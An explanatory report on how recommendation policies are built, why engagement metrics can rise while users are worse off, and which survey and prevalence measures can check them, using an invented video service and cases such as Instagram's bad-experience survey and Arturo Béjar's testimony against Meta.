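# Keeping human oversight of a recommendation policy when engagement metrics look healthy

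## What a recommendation policy is and who oversees it

A recommendation policy is the set of rules and trained models that choose what each user sees and in what order, such as the posts at the top of a social media feed, the next video in a queue or the products shown beneath the one a customer came to buy. Computer scientists call the software a recommender system. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines such systems as the algorithms that select, filter and personalise content, and distinguishes them from search, where the user types a query. A recommender often has no query to answer, so its operator has to decide what counts as a good result.

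Social media companies choose what to recommend mostly by engagement. An engagement metric is a measure of user behaviour, such as watch time, clicks, likes or daily returns. An automated process called the optimiser adjusts the recommendation policy to raise a chosen score. Human oversight means that people pick the score, test changes, look at what users receive, and stop or reverse changes that do harm. Oversight is hardest when every engagement metric looks healthy, because nothing prompts anyone to look further.

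### One feed request

When a user opens an app, the policy has to pick a handful of items, sometimes from billions, without a noticeable wait. A model good enough to assess each item closely would be far too slow to assess them all, so large services work in stages, using fast, rough methods first and slower, more careful ones on the items that remain. On Explore, Instagram's page of suggested photos and videos, the first stage fetches up to 1,500 items, the next cuts them to 100 and the last puts those in order, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026.

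A recommendation system first gathers candidates. The code that X (2026), formerly Twitter, published for its main feed draws on two sources: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from everyone else. To search the second, much larger pool, one neural network turns the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, another turns each post into a similar list, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes the same design and its tradeoff. The service can compute the numbers for posts in advance, which makes the search fast, but the model then cannot use data on how this user has interacted with this item or its author, which is usually the most informative data. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts.

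A heavier model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each remaining item. X lists fifteen such actions, from liking, replying and reposting to blocking the author and reporting the post. These estimates are rough for any one person. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that users engage with less than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are accurate in the aggregate, across millions of users, and their effects also show at that scale.

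Scoring turns the probabilities into one number per item. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

score = Σₖ wₖ × P(action k)

Here P(action k) is the predicted probability that this user takes action k on this item, and wₖ is the weight that the operator gives to that action. Actions that signal displeasure carry negative weights. Suppose a service predicts three actions and has two videos to rank (the numbers are made up for the arithmetic):

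| Video | Watches to the end (weight 1) | Likes (weight 2) | Taps "not interested" (weight −10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.40 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.40 |
| Street quarrel | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.55 + 0.08 − 0.30 = 0.33 |

The cooking lesson goes first, although the user is more likely to sit through the quarrel.

Re-ranking can still change the order after that. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author so that one account does not fill the feed. After selection, it removes posts that its filters class as spam or gore. Meta's engineers describe filtering out items that other models flag as potentially harmful, or moving them down. Lowering an item's ranking score without removing it is called demotion.

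### Where people choose

Much of a recommendation policy is learned from data. X claims that its feed no longer uses any hand-engineered features, which are signals that engineers design to represent what matters about a post. People still decide the weights, the training target and the metrics for judging a release, because the data cannot determine these.

Changing the weights can reorder the videos without any change in the predictions. If the operator of the service above halves the penalty for "not interested" from 10 to 5, the cooking lesson scores 0.45 and the quarrel scores 0.48, so the quarrel ranks above the lesson. The two videos tie at a penalty of 6.5. Setting the weights requires someone to judge how many completed views make up for one annoyed user.

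Real weights have been just as consequential and much more uneven. Facebook's 2018 formula gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 after finding that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, cites former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen's interpretation that Twitter's 2023 formula valued a like at half a retweet, a reply at 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered at 75. Twitter stored these weights separately from its code because staff changed them so often, as Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. X's description of its 2026 code includes the formula but not the weights.

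Some companies have a neural network produce the score directly, with no visible weighted sum, but they still choose how much each action counts. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that the platform first assigns a value to each past like, post or follow by its own rules, and the network then learns from those values. This puts the weights in the training data, where they are harder to find.

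The training target is the behaviour that a model learns to predict. YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, which rewarded misleading thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time. Its researchers explained in 2016 that they counted a finished video as a success, rather than using thumbs-up votes or survey answers, because they had orders of magnitude more data on viewing. Watch time is a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for the actual goal.

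Targets also shift with little notice. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's formula did not appear to predict passive behaviour such as pausing over a tweet, because optimising for pauses favours material that people stare at but would never share. X's 2026 list of targets includes dwelling on a post. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* points out that X has not disclosed which user interactions the new model learned from, or over what period. A target used at one stage of the funnel can also influence another. In Meta's 2023 account of Explore, the lighter ranking model learns to predict which items the heavier one would place near the top, so a bias in the heavier model also affects which items reach it.

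The metrics used to judge releases determine which changes to weights and targets are kept. Moehring and colleagues report that TikTok's two key metrics are retention (whether users come back) and time spent. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recounts how such metrics influenced a release at Facebook in early 2021. The company trained models on user surveys to recognise posts that were "bad for the world" and demoted those posts. Users of the first version saw less objectionable content but also opened the app less often, so Facebook released a weaker version.

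Researchers disagree about how much control anyone has over a recommendation policy. Narayanan thinks engineers have very little, because they have only a few settings for steering an extremely complex system. Howard, Neudert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content*, a study for the British communications regulator Ofcom, that services can reduce risk by changing their designs, though nobody can know in the abstract which design choices matter most. Narayanan is persuasive that engineers can't foresee much of what a change will do, but less persuasive that they have little control. Anyone with access can change a weight in a minute, and they can learn its effects by trying it on users while keeping the power to undo it.

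### Tests, dashboards and guardrails

The standard way to try it is an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. If a service changed its policy for everyone in December and watch time rose, the holidays might explain the rise. If it instead changed the policy for a random half of its users, both halves would have the same holidays, and any difference between them would come from the policy or from chance. Howard and colleagues therefore class such experiments as causal evidence, and counts of what users happened to see as mostly descriptive. They also note that the experiments are expensive, because a company needs large stores of data, a testing platform and skilled people to run it.

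An engagement dashboard lists the result for each metric as the difference between the two versions, usually with some indication of whether chance could explain that difference. Some metrics are goals, and others are guardrail metrics, which a new version must not worsen beyond a set limit even if it improves other metrics. For instance, a team might reject a version that increases watch time if it also raises the rate of app crashes by more than 0.1%.

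Software can run much of the cycle. Explore has hundreds of adjustable settings, and Meta's 2023 account describes tuning them by Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next. Engineers choose the settings to tune, the goal metric and the limits on how far certain other metrics may fall. The method does the rest, sometimes taking more than a month. A faster variant uses historical data and takes hours to set up, but it depends on a strong correlation between results on the old data and the behaviour of live users. In either case, people contribute mainly at the start, when they choose the goal and limits. If the goal and limits all concern engagement, such as increasing watch time without sacrificing likes, a change can pass every check without anyone having measured whether users are better off.

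### Who does what

Job titles vary, but the division of labour is fairly standard. Ranking engineers build the models and propose most of the changes, of which there are many. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes constant experimentation at every layer of Instagram's ranking, which also orders comments and selects notifications. Data scientists design the tests and interpret the results. Trust and safety staff write and enforce the rules on what users may post, and supply the harm scores used in demoting content. Product heads own the targets and normally have the main say in the launch review, the meeting or procedure for deciding whether to release a tested change. Executives set the company's goals and settle the disputes that reach them.

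Moehring and colleagues observe that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, so the people with most influence over a release often stand to gain if it goes ahead. Responsibility for harm can be much less clear. According to Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025), Ofcom found that two-thirds of platforms had named nobody responsible for ensuring their risk assessments were robust. The foundation is a campaign group, and those assessments cover far more than recommendation, but a company that has put nobody in charge of them is unlikely to have made someone responsible for harm from its feed.

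Trust and safety teams already deal with harmful content, but overseeing a recommendation policy differs from their usual task. A moderator checks whether one post breaks a rule, while someone overseeing the policy examines what it shows, how often and to whom, and how a month of it affects people. In the pipeline that Moehring and colleagues describe, moderation comes before candidate gathering, so the policy selects from items that have already passed. It can still cause harm that removing posts does not fix. The same report lists compulsive use and lost sleep among the harms that can arise even if no single item is objectionable.

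Recommendation and moderation overlap in demotion, where a model's estimate that a post is, for example, hate speech lowers its rank. They can also miss the same illegal posts. Howard and colleagues point out that an evaluator measuring how often a policy recommends such posts needs a better way to detect them than the moderation system has, because that system would already have removed the ones it could detect.

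### An invented service

The rest of this report uses a fictional video service, with made-up figures, as its running example. The service has 20 million daily users, and its current recommendation policy is policy A. The ranking engineers have built a candidate to replace it, policy B, and the data scientists have run a two-week A/B test with 1 million users on each policy.

Users on policy A watched for an average of 50 minutes a day and users on policy B for 51, a rise of 2%. If the effect held across all 20 million users, it would add about 333,000 hours of viewing a day. Likes and daily returns also rose under B. User reports, the complaints that people file against individual videos, were flat.

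By the usual standards this is a good result. The goal metric is up, two other engagement metrics also improved, and the one measure of complaints has not changed. The engineers would like to release B to everyone, and the product head has a watch-time target to meet. The remaining decision is whether to launch B, given that the test did not record what users watched in the extra minute or whether they were glad of it.

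## Why engagement can rise while users are worse off

Users may have spent Policy B's extra minute of viewing on videos that they found hard to stop watching and later wished they had skipped. A company that tunes its policy for engagement assumes that people's choices show what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. It is often good enough, but it can fail in several ways even when the company means its users no harm.

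### Temptation counted as preference

At a party, a guest empties the bowl of potato chips and the host refills it. The guest may love chips, or may have been eating without thinking and hoping that someone would move the bowl. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of media platforms in which each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. The model also assumes that the platform wants only to make users happy, so any failure to do so comes from misreading their behaviour.

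The user takes items one at a time. Each costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing, and yields v̄ on average for as long as system 2 remains interested. System 2 stays interested after each item with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one whether or not system 2 has had enough. The authors call p the moreishness of the content. It keeps the user on the app for an average of p/(1 − p) items after system 2 has lost interest, and these cost W apiece and yield nothing. Over a whole session:

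expected items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A user who expects a net value below zero does not open the app. The table shows made-up cases with W = 1 and v̄ = 1.5.

| Content | q | p | Items watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds interest longer | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 4/5 | 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
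| More moreish still | 4/5 | 7/10 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

If sessions grow from five items to six, the platform cannot tell from that figure whether users gained half a unit of value or lost a full unit. If it keeps increasing moreishness, the pull that content exerts on users to keep consuming, engagement keeps rising until the user quits the platform altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero.

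Users can benefit from more moreish content, up to a point, if it also gives more value per item. The paper shows that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value when no content is very moreish and all of it is worth roughly the same per item. Otherwise, the most engaging content may be more moreish than what would serve the user best, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

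*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing judged its progress largely by its share of searches and its revenue. In a blog post about the paper, Linden (2012) explains that revenue rose because the ordinary results were so bad that people clicked on the advertisements.

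Queries per user equal sessions per user multiplied by queries per session, and they rose because poor results made each search take more attempts. Bing's guiding metric, according to HackerNoon's *An interview with Ronny Kohavi on trustworthy experiments*, was sessions per user, which rises when people come back with new things to look up. A search query is evidence that the user wanted something in particular. People seldom open a video feed with one task in mind, so a longer session gives the feed's operator no comparable sign that something has gone wrong.

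A simpler calculation shows how strong temptation must be before engagement points the wrong way. Let the engagement that an item attracts be y = v + t, where v is its value to the user and t is temptation, the part of the viewing that the user would not endorse on reflection. Across all the items that a policy might show, the average change in value for each extra unit of engagement is the slope of v on y:

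slope = (var v + cov(v, t)) / var y

Here var is the variance, a measure of spread, and cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to be high where the other is low. Suppose value has a standard deviation of 1, temptation has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.6. The covariance is then −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2, and the variance of y is 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6, so the slope is (1 − 1.2)/2.6, or about −0.08. An optimiser that picks the more engaging of these items will, on average, pick slightly less valuable ones.

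The slope is positive whenever var v + cov(v, t) is above zero, that is, whenever the correlation between v and t is above −(standard deviation of v)/(standard deviation of t). In the example, that threshold is −0.5, and with no correlation the slope would be 0.2. If value varies more between items than temptation does, the slope is positive whatever the correlation. Higher engagement predicts lower value only where temptation varies more than value and more tempting items tend fairly strongly to be less valuable.

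Kleinberg and colleagues derive a related condition for sessions of different lengths on the same content. Longer sessions always have higher value if interest is more persistent than temptation (q greater than p) and an item gives the user more than twice what they give up to consume it, and always have lower value if both inequalities are reversed.

These conditions depend on the content, so they can hold for one part of a service and fail for another. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each, the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have put first and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including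 whether they wanted to see others like it.

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the service. Users in the audit nevertheless rated the tweets it selected only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and rated its political selections 0.18 lower. The political tweets it selected expressed far more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17). That pattern would fit a slope that is close to zero for tweets in general and negative for political ones.

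The audit covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole. Survey answers are also an imperfect measure of what is good for people. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because users saw fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward their own side.

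Facebook reported a similar gap in 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Massachi (2022) uses that statement to make a case against engagement ranking in *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose*, a slide deck from an association of people who have worked on platform safety. He argues that if harmful items attract more engagement, a ranking that predicts engagement well will place them near the top.

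### Averages that hide a small group

An average gain of one minute a day under policy B could mean that every user watched one more minute, or that 5% of users watched 20 more minutes and the rest watched as much as before. In the second case, the increase would come from 50,000 of the million users who tried policy B. After a full release, that 5% would be a million people, each watching about 120 more hours a year. The average can rise even when most people watch less. For example, if 10% of users watch 19 more minutes a day and everyone else watches one minute less, the average still rises by one minute.

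Viewing time is uneven enough to make this a practical worry. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment on X. Participants had the feed open for an average of 43.8 minutes a day, but the median was 19.2 minutes because heavy users pulled up the average. Exposure to hostile political posts was even more uneven. The software moved an average of 85 such posts a day down each treated user's feed, but the median was 22.

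Twenty extra minutes of viewing might be a pleasure for someone recovering from an operation and a problem for someone who has stopped sleeping properly. The invented service can't tell from the average which kind of user it has. The flat count of user reports doesn't help either, because someone who has watched too many videos has no particular video to report.

Some groups cannot be expected to complain. *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* (Liu and Dean, 2022) discusses the violent and sexual videos that a writer found on YouTube Kids in 2017. Young children may not realise that a video is disturbing, or may not know how to react. Such videos can therefore keep their watch time, and may go unflagged until an adult sees them. YouTube later moved towards creators it had approved in advance.

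An average can also combine groups that the policy treats very differently. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and compared the answers with the values expressed in the posts that X's algorithm promoted. The average correlation between the two was −0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans. An operator who looked only at the overall figure would see a modest mismatch but miss that it fell mostly on Democrats.

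### Users who leave and drop out of the figures

Many dashboards divide viewing time by the number of people who used the service that day. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 90 watch for 50 minutes and ten watch for 20, so the average is 47 minutes. If the ten light users quit, the average rises about 6% to 50 minutes, although nobody is watching more and total viewing has fallen. Dividing by the original 100 users, with those who left counted as zero, gives an average of 45 minutes, which reflects the loss.

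Kleinberg and colleagues remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the most engaged users. In their model, as content becomes more moreish, a user's sessions get longer even as the user gets less and less from them, until the user quits. Real users would reach that point at different times, so a service might see average engagement climb for months while a small, steady number of departures looks much like ordinary turnover.

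Daily returns rose under policy B, which is some evidence that users didn't leave in large numbers during the two weeks, but little evidence about the following year. Linden recalls that pop-up advertisements won their A/B tests at Amazon and stayed up for months. The company took them down only when staff could show that they were hurting customers' long-term happiness and long-term revenue.

Departures can also distort research on users' wellbeing. If a more hostile feed drives away the people it upsets most, a survey of those who stay will make it look milder than it is. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 1,662 people qualified and 1,256 finished, but the researchers found no sign that dropout rates depended on which feed people received.

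### Creators who adapt to the ranking

People who make videos for a living notice which ones a policy promotes, and make more of them. Liu and Dean recount that after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour posts with long comments, BuzzFeed's chief executive wrote in an email of a "pressure to make bad content or underperform". They think it plausible that long comments were only weakly correlated with hostility while Facebook was developing the metric, and that the correlation became strong only once people began responding to the metric.

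Launching a policy can change the covariance in the formula above. Suppose value and temptation are uncorrelated among the videos available during a test, so the slope is 0.2 and higher engagement weakly predicts higher value. After the launch, creators of weaker videos find that they can compensate by opening with a cliffhanger or a quarrel, and the correlation falls to −0.6. The slope is now −0.08, so higher engagement predicts slightly lower value, but the test results that justified the launch still describe the old videos.

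An ordinary A/B test is poorly suited to detecting harm from creators who make worse videos in response to a new policy. At the invented service, policy B reaches one million of 20 million users, so creators still get 95% of their audience under policy A and have little reason to change. Even if some do, both policies draw from the same pool of videos, so the worse videos would reach both groups of users and most of the damage would not show up in a comparison between them.

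Massachi compares the pull of engagement to gravity. If a company bans one profitable kind of bad behaviour but leaves the reward in place, people look for the next kind, and the reward for finding it grows. He says the same of employees, who may unintentionally undo a colleague's protective change because their own targets reward engagement. His account rests on experience inside companies rather than on measurement. It suggests that audits such as the one by Milli and colleagues may understate the full effect of engagement ranking, a limitation they acknowledge. Their audit compares the ranked feed with a chronological one, but the people whose tweets appeared in the chronological feed had already had years to learn what the ranking rewards.

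### Feedback from the policy into its own training data

A recommendation policy learns from what users did with the items it showed them, so its past choices affect its future estimates. Suppose a service starts by showing a viewer equal numbers of cooking lessons and street quarrels, and the viewer finishes 40% of the lessons and 55% of the quarrels. Each month, the service sets the mix in proportion to the previous month's finished views. Quarrels make up 58% of the feed after one month and 83% after five, although the viewer's taste has not changed.

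A model that predicts how often the viewer finishes each kind of video avoids this error, because it accounts for how many of each kind were shown. But it still has the least data about the kinds the policy rarely shows. If it wrongly estimates that someone dislikes documentaries, the policy stops offering them, and the viewer gets few chances to correct the estimate.

Liu and Dean compare a recommender with a car's automatic driving system. Engineers can put sensors on the car to check its speed and position, but the recommender receives clicks and watch time, which are not enough to establish whether a person has become more depressed. Retraining on more of the same data does not add the missing information. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites earlier work on performative prediction, in which predictions change the behaviour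 they are meant to predict. In that situation, repeated retraining can fail to reach the outcome that is best for users.

On X, replies may feed such a loop. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts people liked and reposted matched their stated values fairly well, but the posts they replied to matched less well. For Democrats, the correlation between replies and stated values was slightly negative. People often reply in order to argue, and X gives predicted replies more weight than predicted likes, so the policy may respond to each argument by showing more posts to argue with. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers call for a causal test of it. They had labelled engagement data from only 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagements.

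How far such loops carry people is in dispute. Massachi describes a "rabbit hole" in which engagement with borderline posts leads the ranking to show more of them. Milli and colleagues cite later research on YouTube that found people often reached politically extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Those viewers may have sought out the channels, but a subscription can also follow from an earlier recommendation, so it is hard to tell how many of these visits the recommendation policy caused.

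### How far engagement can be trusted

Personalised recommendations do help people find things they want, and engagement is part of the evidence. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) fits a model of viewing choices to data from two million Netflix users in the United States. It estimates that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to the type of recommender it used a decade earlier, by 12% if it showed everyone the most popular titles, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. The first two changes would also narrow the range of titles people watch.

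The paper, most of whose authors worked for Netflix, cites earlier research in which engagement and variety correlate strongly with long-term satisfaction and retention. It still does not make precise claims about how much the recommendations are worth to users. That restraint is right, because the model was not designed to distinguish films people enjoyed from films they merely kept watching. Netflix is also a favourable case because its customers pay a monthly fee, can cancel, and choose among about 7,000 films and series rather than an endless supply of short clips.

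There is some direct evidence that personalisation can benefit users. Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a list of bestsellers did, though some gained much more than others. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven large platforms agreed that adding users' survey answers to ranking can improve retention. If so, companies that serve people's considered preferences may keep more users, and retention deserves more trust than minutes watched. But retention is still a proxy, and continued use does not prove that a service benefits its users. Kleinberg and colleagues point to experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some were happier.

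The largest experiments on political attitudes also give reason for caution about claiming harm. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users and found no significant effect on hostility between parties over periods from two weeks to three months. However, switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and switching only some users leaves creators' incentives as they were. The results count against the idea that ranking quickly makes individuals more partisan, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen if a whole service changed its policy.

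Piccardi and colleagues made a narrower change and did find an effect. In the summer of 2024 they recruited American users of X who identified as Democrats or Republicans and had at least some politics in their feeds. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or partisan hostility and marked those with at least four. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it moved marked posts down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

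People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, on a scale of 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Anger reported while scrolling fell by about five points out of 100 among those who saw fewer and rose by about as much among those who saw more, though the effects on emotion had disappeared by the final survey. These are modest changes from one week. The differences in engagement, measured by sessions, time spent, likes and reposts, were not statistically significant.

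Showing users fewer hostile posts may reduce engagement. In a study of 727 people, users shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of what they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group. That fall of about a sixth could not be distinguished from chance, and the researchers expect any real effect to be small. A fall of that size would be unmistakable in a test with a million users on each version, and launch reviewers who looked only at engagement would count it against the feed that made people less angry.

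## Choosing measures that can contradict the dashboard

Watch time, likes and daily returns rose under policy B, but they could have risen just as much if the policy had mostly made videos harder to stop watching. To detect that, the invented service needs at least one measure that can get worse while engagement improves. Its staff can look for one by imagining a specific harm, such as teenagers losing sleep, and asking which numbers on the dashboard would change if it happened. If none would, the service needs a new measure for that harm.

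A team can check the dashboard by asking users, having reviewers label what users saw, or searching the usage logs for something other than the average. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how large companies do this. It came out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven major platforms, three universities and an institute. Some of its evidence is anonymous reports from the companies, which outsiders can't check, but it also draws on published research and leaked Facebook documents.

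### Satisfaction and regret

A service can ask about one item ("Was this video worth your time?") or about the app as a whole. Item questions appear after a small random share of views. Random selection helps because a small minority of users often produces most of the likes and comments, so engagement data mainly reflect that minority. Item questions can also reveal viewing that people do not endorse. The invented service might ask "Would you rather have skipped this video?" at the start of the user's next session, when the video is no longer tempting them.

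The wording of a survey question affects the answers. Workshop participants had often gotten significantly different answers when they asked whether a post makes the user angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry. Several also said it was hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is a low bar. One YouTube survey used a scale that ran from "not good" and "good" to "absolutely outstanding", so that most of the options distinguished degrees of approval.

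Survey answers about overall satisfaction barely move when a ranking changes. In one test of Facebook's 2018 ranking change, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had the new ranking and users who had gone six months without it. A Facebook document from 2020 described measures of sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

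If the invented service set a limit on overall satisfaction, almost any policy would pass, and the steady line might reassure reviewers. Answers to narrower questions are more sensitive to policy changes. One platform told the workshop that it is possible to reduce the unwanted contact teenagers get from strangers, but quite difficult to increase general well-being.

### Bad experiences

A survey can instead ask whether something specific happened to the user in the past week. Meta was already running one such survey, TRIPS, across Facebook and Instagram when Instagram built a broader one in 2021. The newer survey covered 22 problems, from bullying and unwanted sexual advances to app crashes and too many ads, according to an internal slide deck that became public as a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024).

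Instagram surveyed a random sample of users between 27 June and 8 July 2021. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, puts the sample at almost 240,000 people. Each person answered questions about five of the 22 problems, chosen at random. They could reply "yes, during the last 7 days", "yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "no". The middle option reduces over-reporting, because people with an older experience might otherwise count it as recent. Anyone who reported one or more problems then answered follow-up questions about one of them, including where in the app it happened and whether they knew the person responsible.

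Instagram also surveyed a holdout, a random group of users who had not received its well-being team's recent changes. Compared with the holdout, other users were less likely to report disturbing violence and more likely to report worries about data privacy. Without the holdout, Instagram could not have told whether its changes or something else had caused a shift in users' answers.

In the past week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five problems. The share was 54.1% among those aged 13 to 15, 57.3% among those aged 16 to 17, and 31.2% among those aged 45 and over. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, while 8.6% of girls and 14.4% of boys had been bullied.

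The headline figure overstates how many people suffered harm in the usual sense, because it includes those whose only complaint was a crash or too many advertisements. It also understates how many had any of the 22 problems, because each person answered about five at most. Much of what people reported had little to do with recommendations. For example, 68.6% of the unwanted sexual advances came through direct messages. A service that wants to judge its feed should ask where each problem happened and count those in the feed separately.

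Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who worked on well-being at Instagram as a consultant from 2019 to 2021, helped bring about the survey. In Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, he recalls that goals for reducing harm kept disappearing when senior executives reviewed them, and that he wanted data strong enough to persuade a data-driven company. In October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg some of the results, including that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week.

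That figure used the wrong denominator. Béjar (2023), in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, explains that the age columns he received gave percentages of the teenagers who had reported some bad experience, not of all teenagers. Since 54.1% of that age group had reported one, the share of the whole group would be 24.4% × 54.1%, or about 13%, which is still very high for a single week. This matches the revised figure he later gave the Senate, as reported in Rappler's *Whistleblower tells US Congress Meta failed in protecting teens' safety*.

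### A rate per view and a rate per person

Companies more often publish prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks the platform's written rules. To estimate it, a company draws a random sample of views, has reviewers check the content against the rules, and divides the number of violating views by the number sampled. Because the sample consists of views, a violating video counts for more the more it is watched. The method doesn't depend on user complaints, so it can catch violations that users enjoy or fail to recognise.

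Prevalence misses harm that the rules do not cover. In his email, Béjar described how someone commented "get back to the kitchen" on his 16-year-old daughter's post about cars. The comment upset her deeply but broke no rule. A reviewer who sees one item at a time also can't tell that a diet video was the fortieth someone saw that evening.

In August 2026 Béjar testified against Meta in a case brought by a coalition of American states. According to the Los Angeles Times' *What Meta's $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media*, he told the court that Zuckerberg would answer questions about harm by talking about prevalence, and that the harm was "100 to 400 times" what prevalence accounted for. He gave the example of a video that cuts out just before a falling body lands. Viewers find it distressing, he said, but the part that would violate the policy is missing.

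Different denominators could produce a ratio of that size even if the rules covered every harm. Let p be the prevalence and n the number of items that a person views in a week. If violating views fall on people at random, the share of people who see at least one is:

weekly reach = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that 5 in every 10,000 views are of content that breaks the rules, and that everyone views 350 items a week. Prevalence is then 0.05%. If the violating views are spread randomly across users, weekly reach (the share of users who see at least one violation) is about 16%, which is 320 times as high. If the same number of violating views all went to 1% of users, each of them would see 17 or 18 a week, and weekly reach would fall to 1% while prevalence stayed at 0.05%.

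So prevalence can't show how many people a problem affects, and dividing a survey rate by prevalence doesn't show how much harm the rules miss. Suppose both measures used the same definition of harm and everyone viewed 350 items a week. If prevalence were p, the average person would see 350p violating items, and the share of people who saw at least one could not be higher than that average. The ratio therefore could not exceed 350. A larger ratio would mean that the survey had picked up something else, such as material the rules allow, private messages or mistaken answers.

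Béjar has better evidence than the ratio for his view that the rules were too narrow. His notes on the internal documents describe Facebook research, based on data from 2018, in which users rated borderline content as just as harmful as content that broke the rules. In his email, he also asked what percentage of the content behind people's bad experiences violated policy, which is the missing measurement. A company could get it by asking survey respondents to identify the content and having reviewers check it against policy. It could also use sampled viewing histories to convert prevalence into weekly reach, so that both rates were percentages of people.

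Meta denied the states' allegations. *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyer told the court the company was sensitive to the risks to teenagers, tried to address them and did not deceive the public. *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Béjar acknowledged under cross-examination that Meta employs hundreds of people on safety and that he had lacked access to some resources as an outside contractor. Meta then settled for $17 billion without admitting wrongdoing, and the trial ended without a finding on the ratio.

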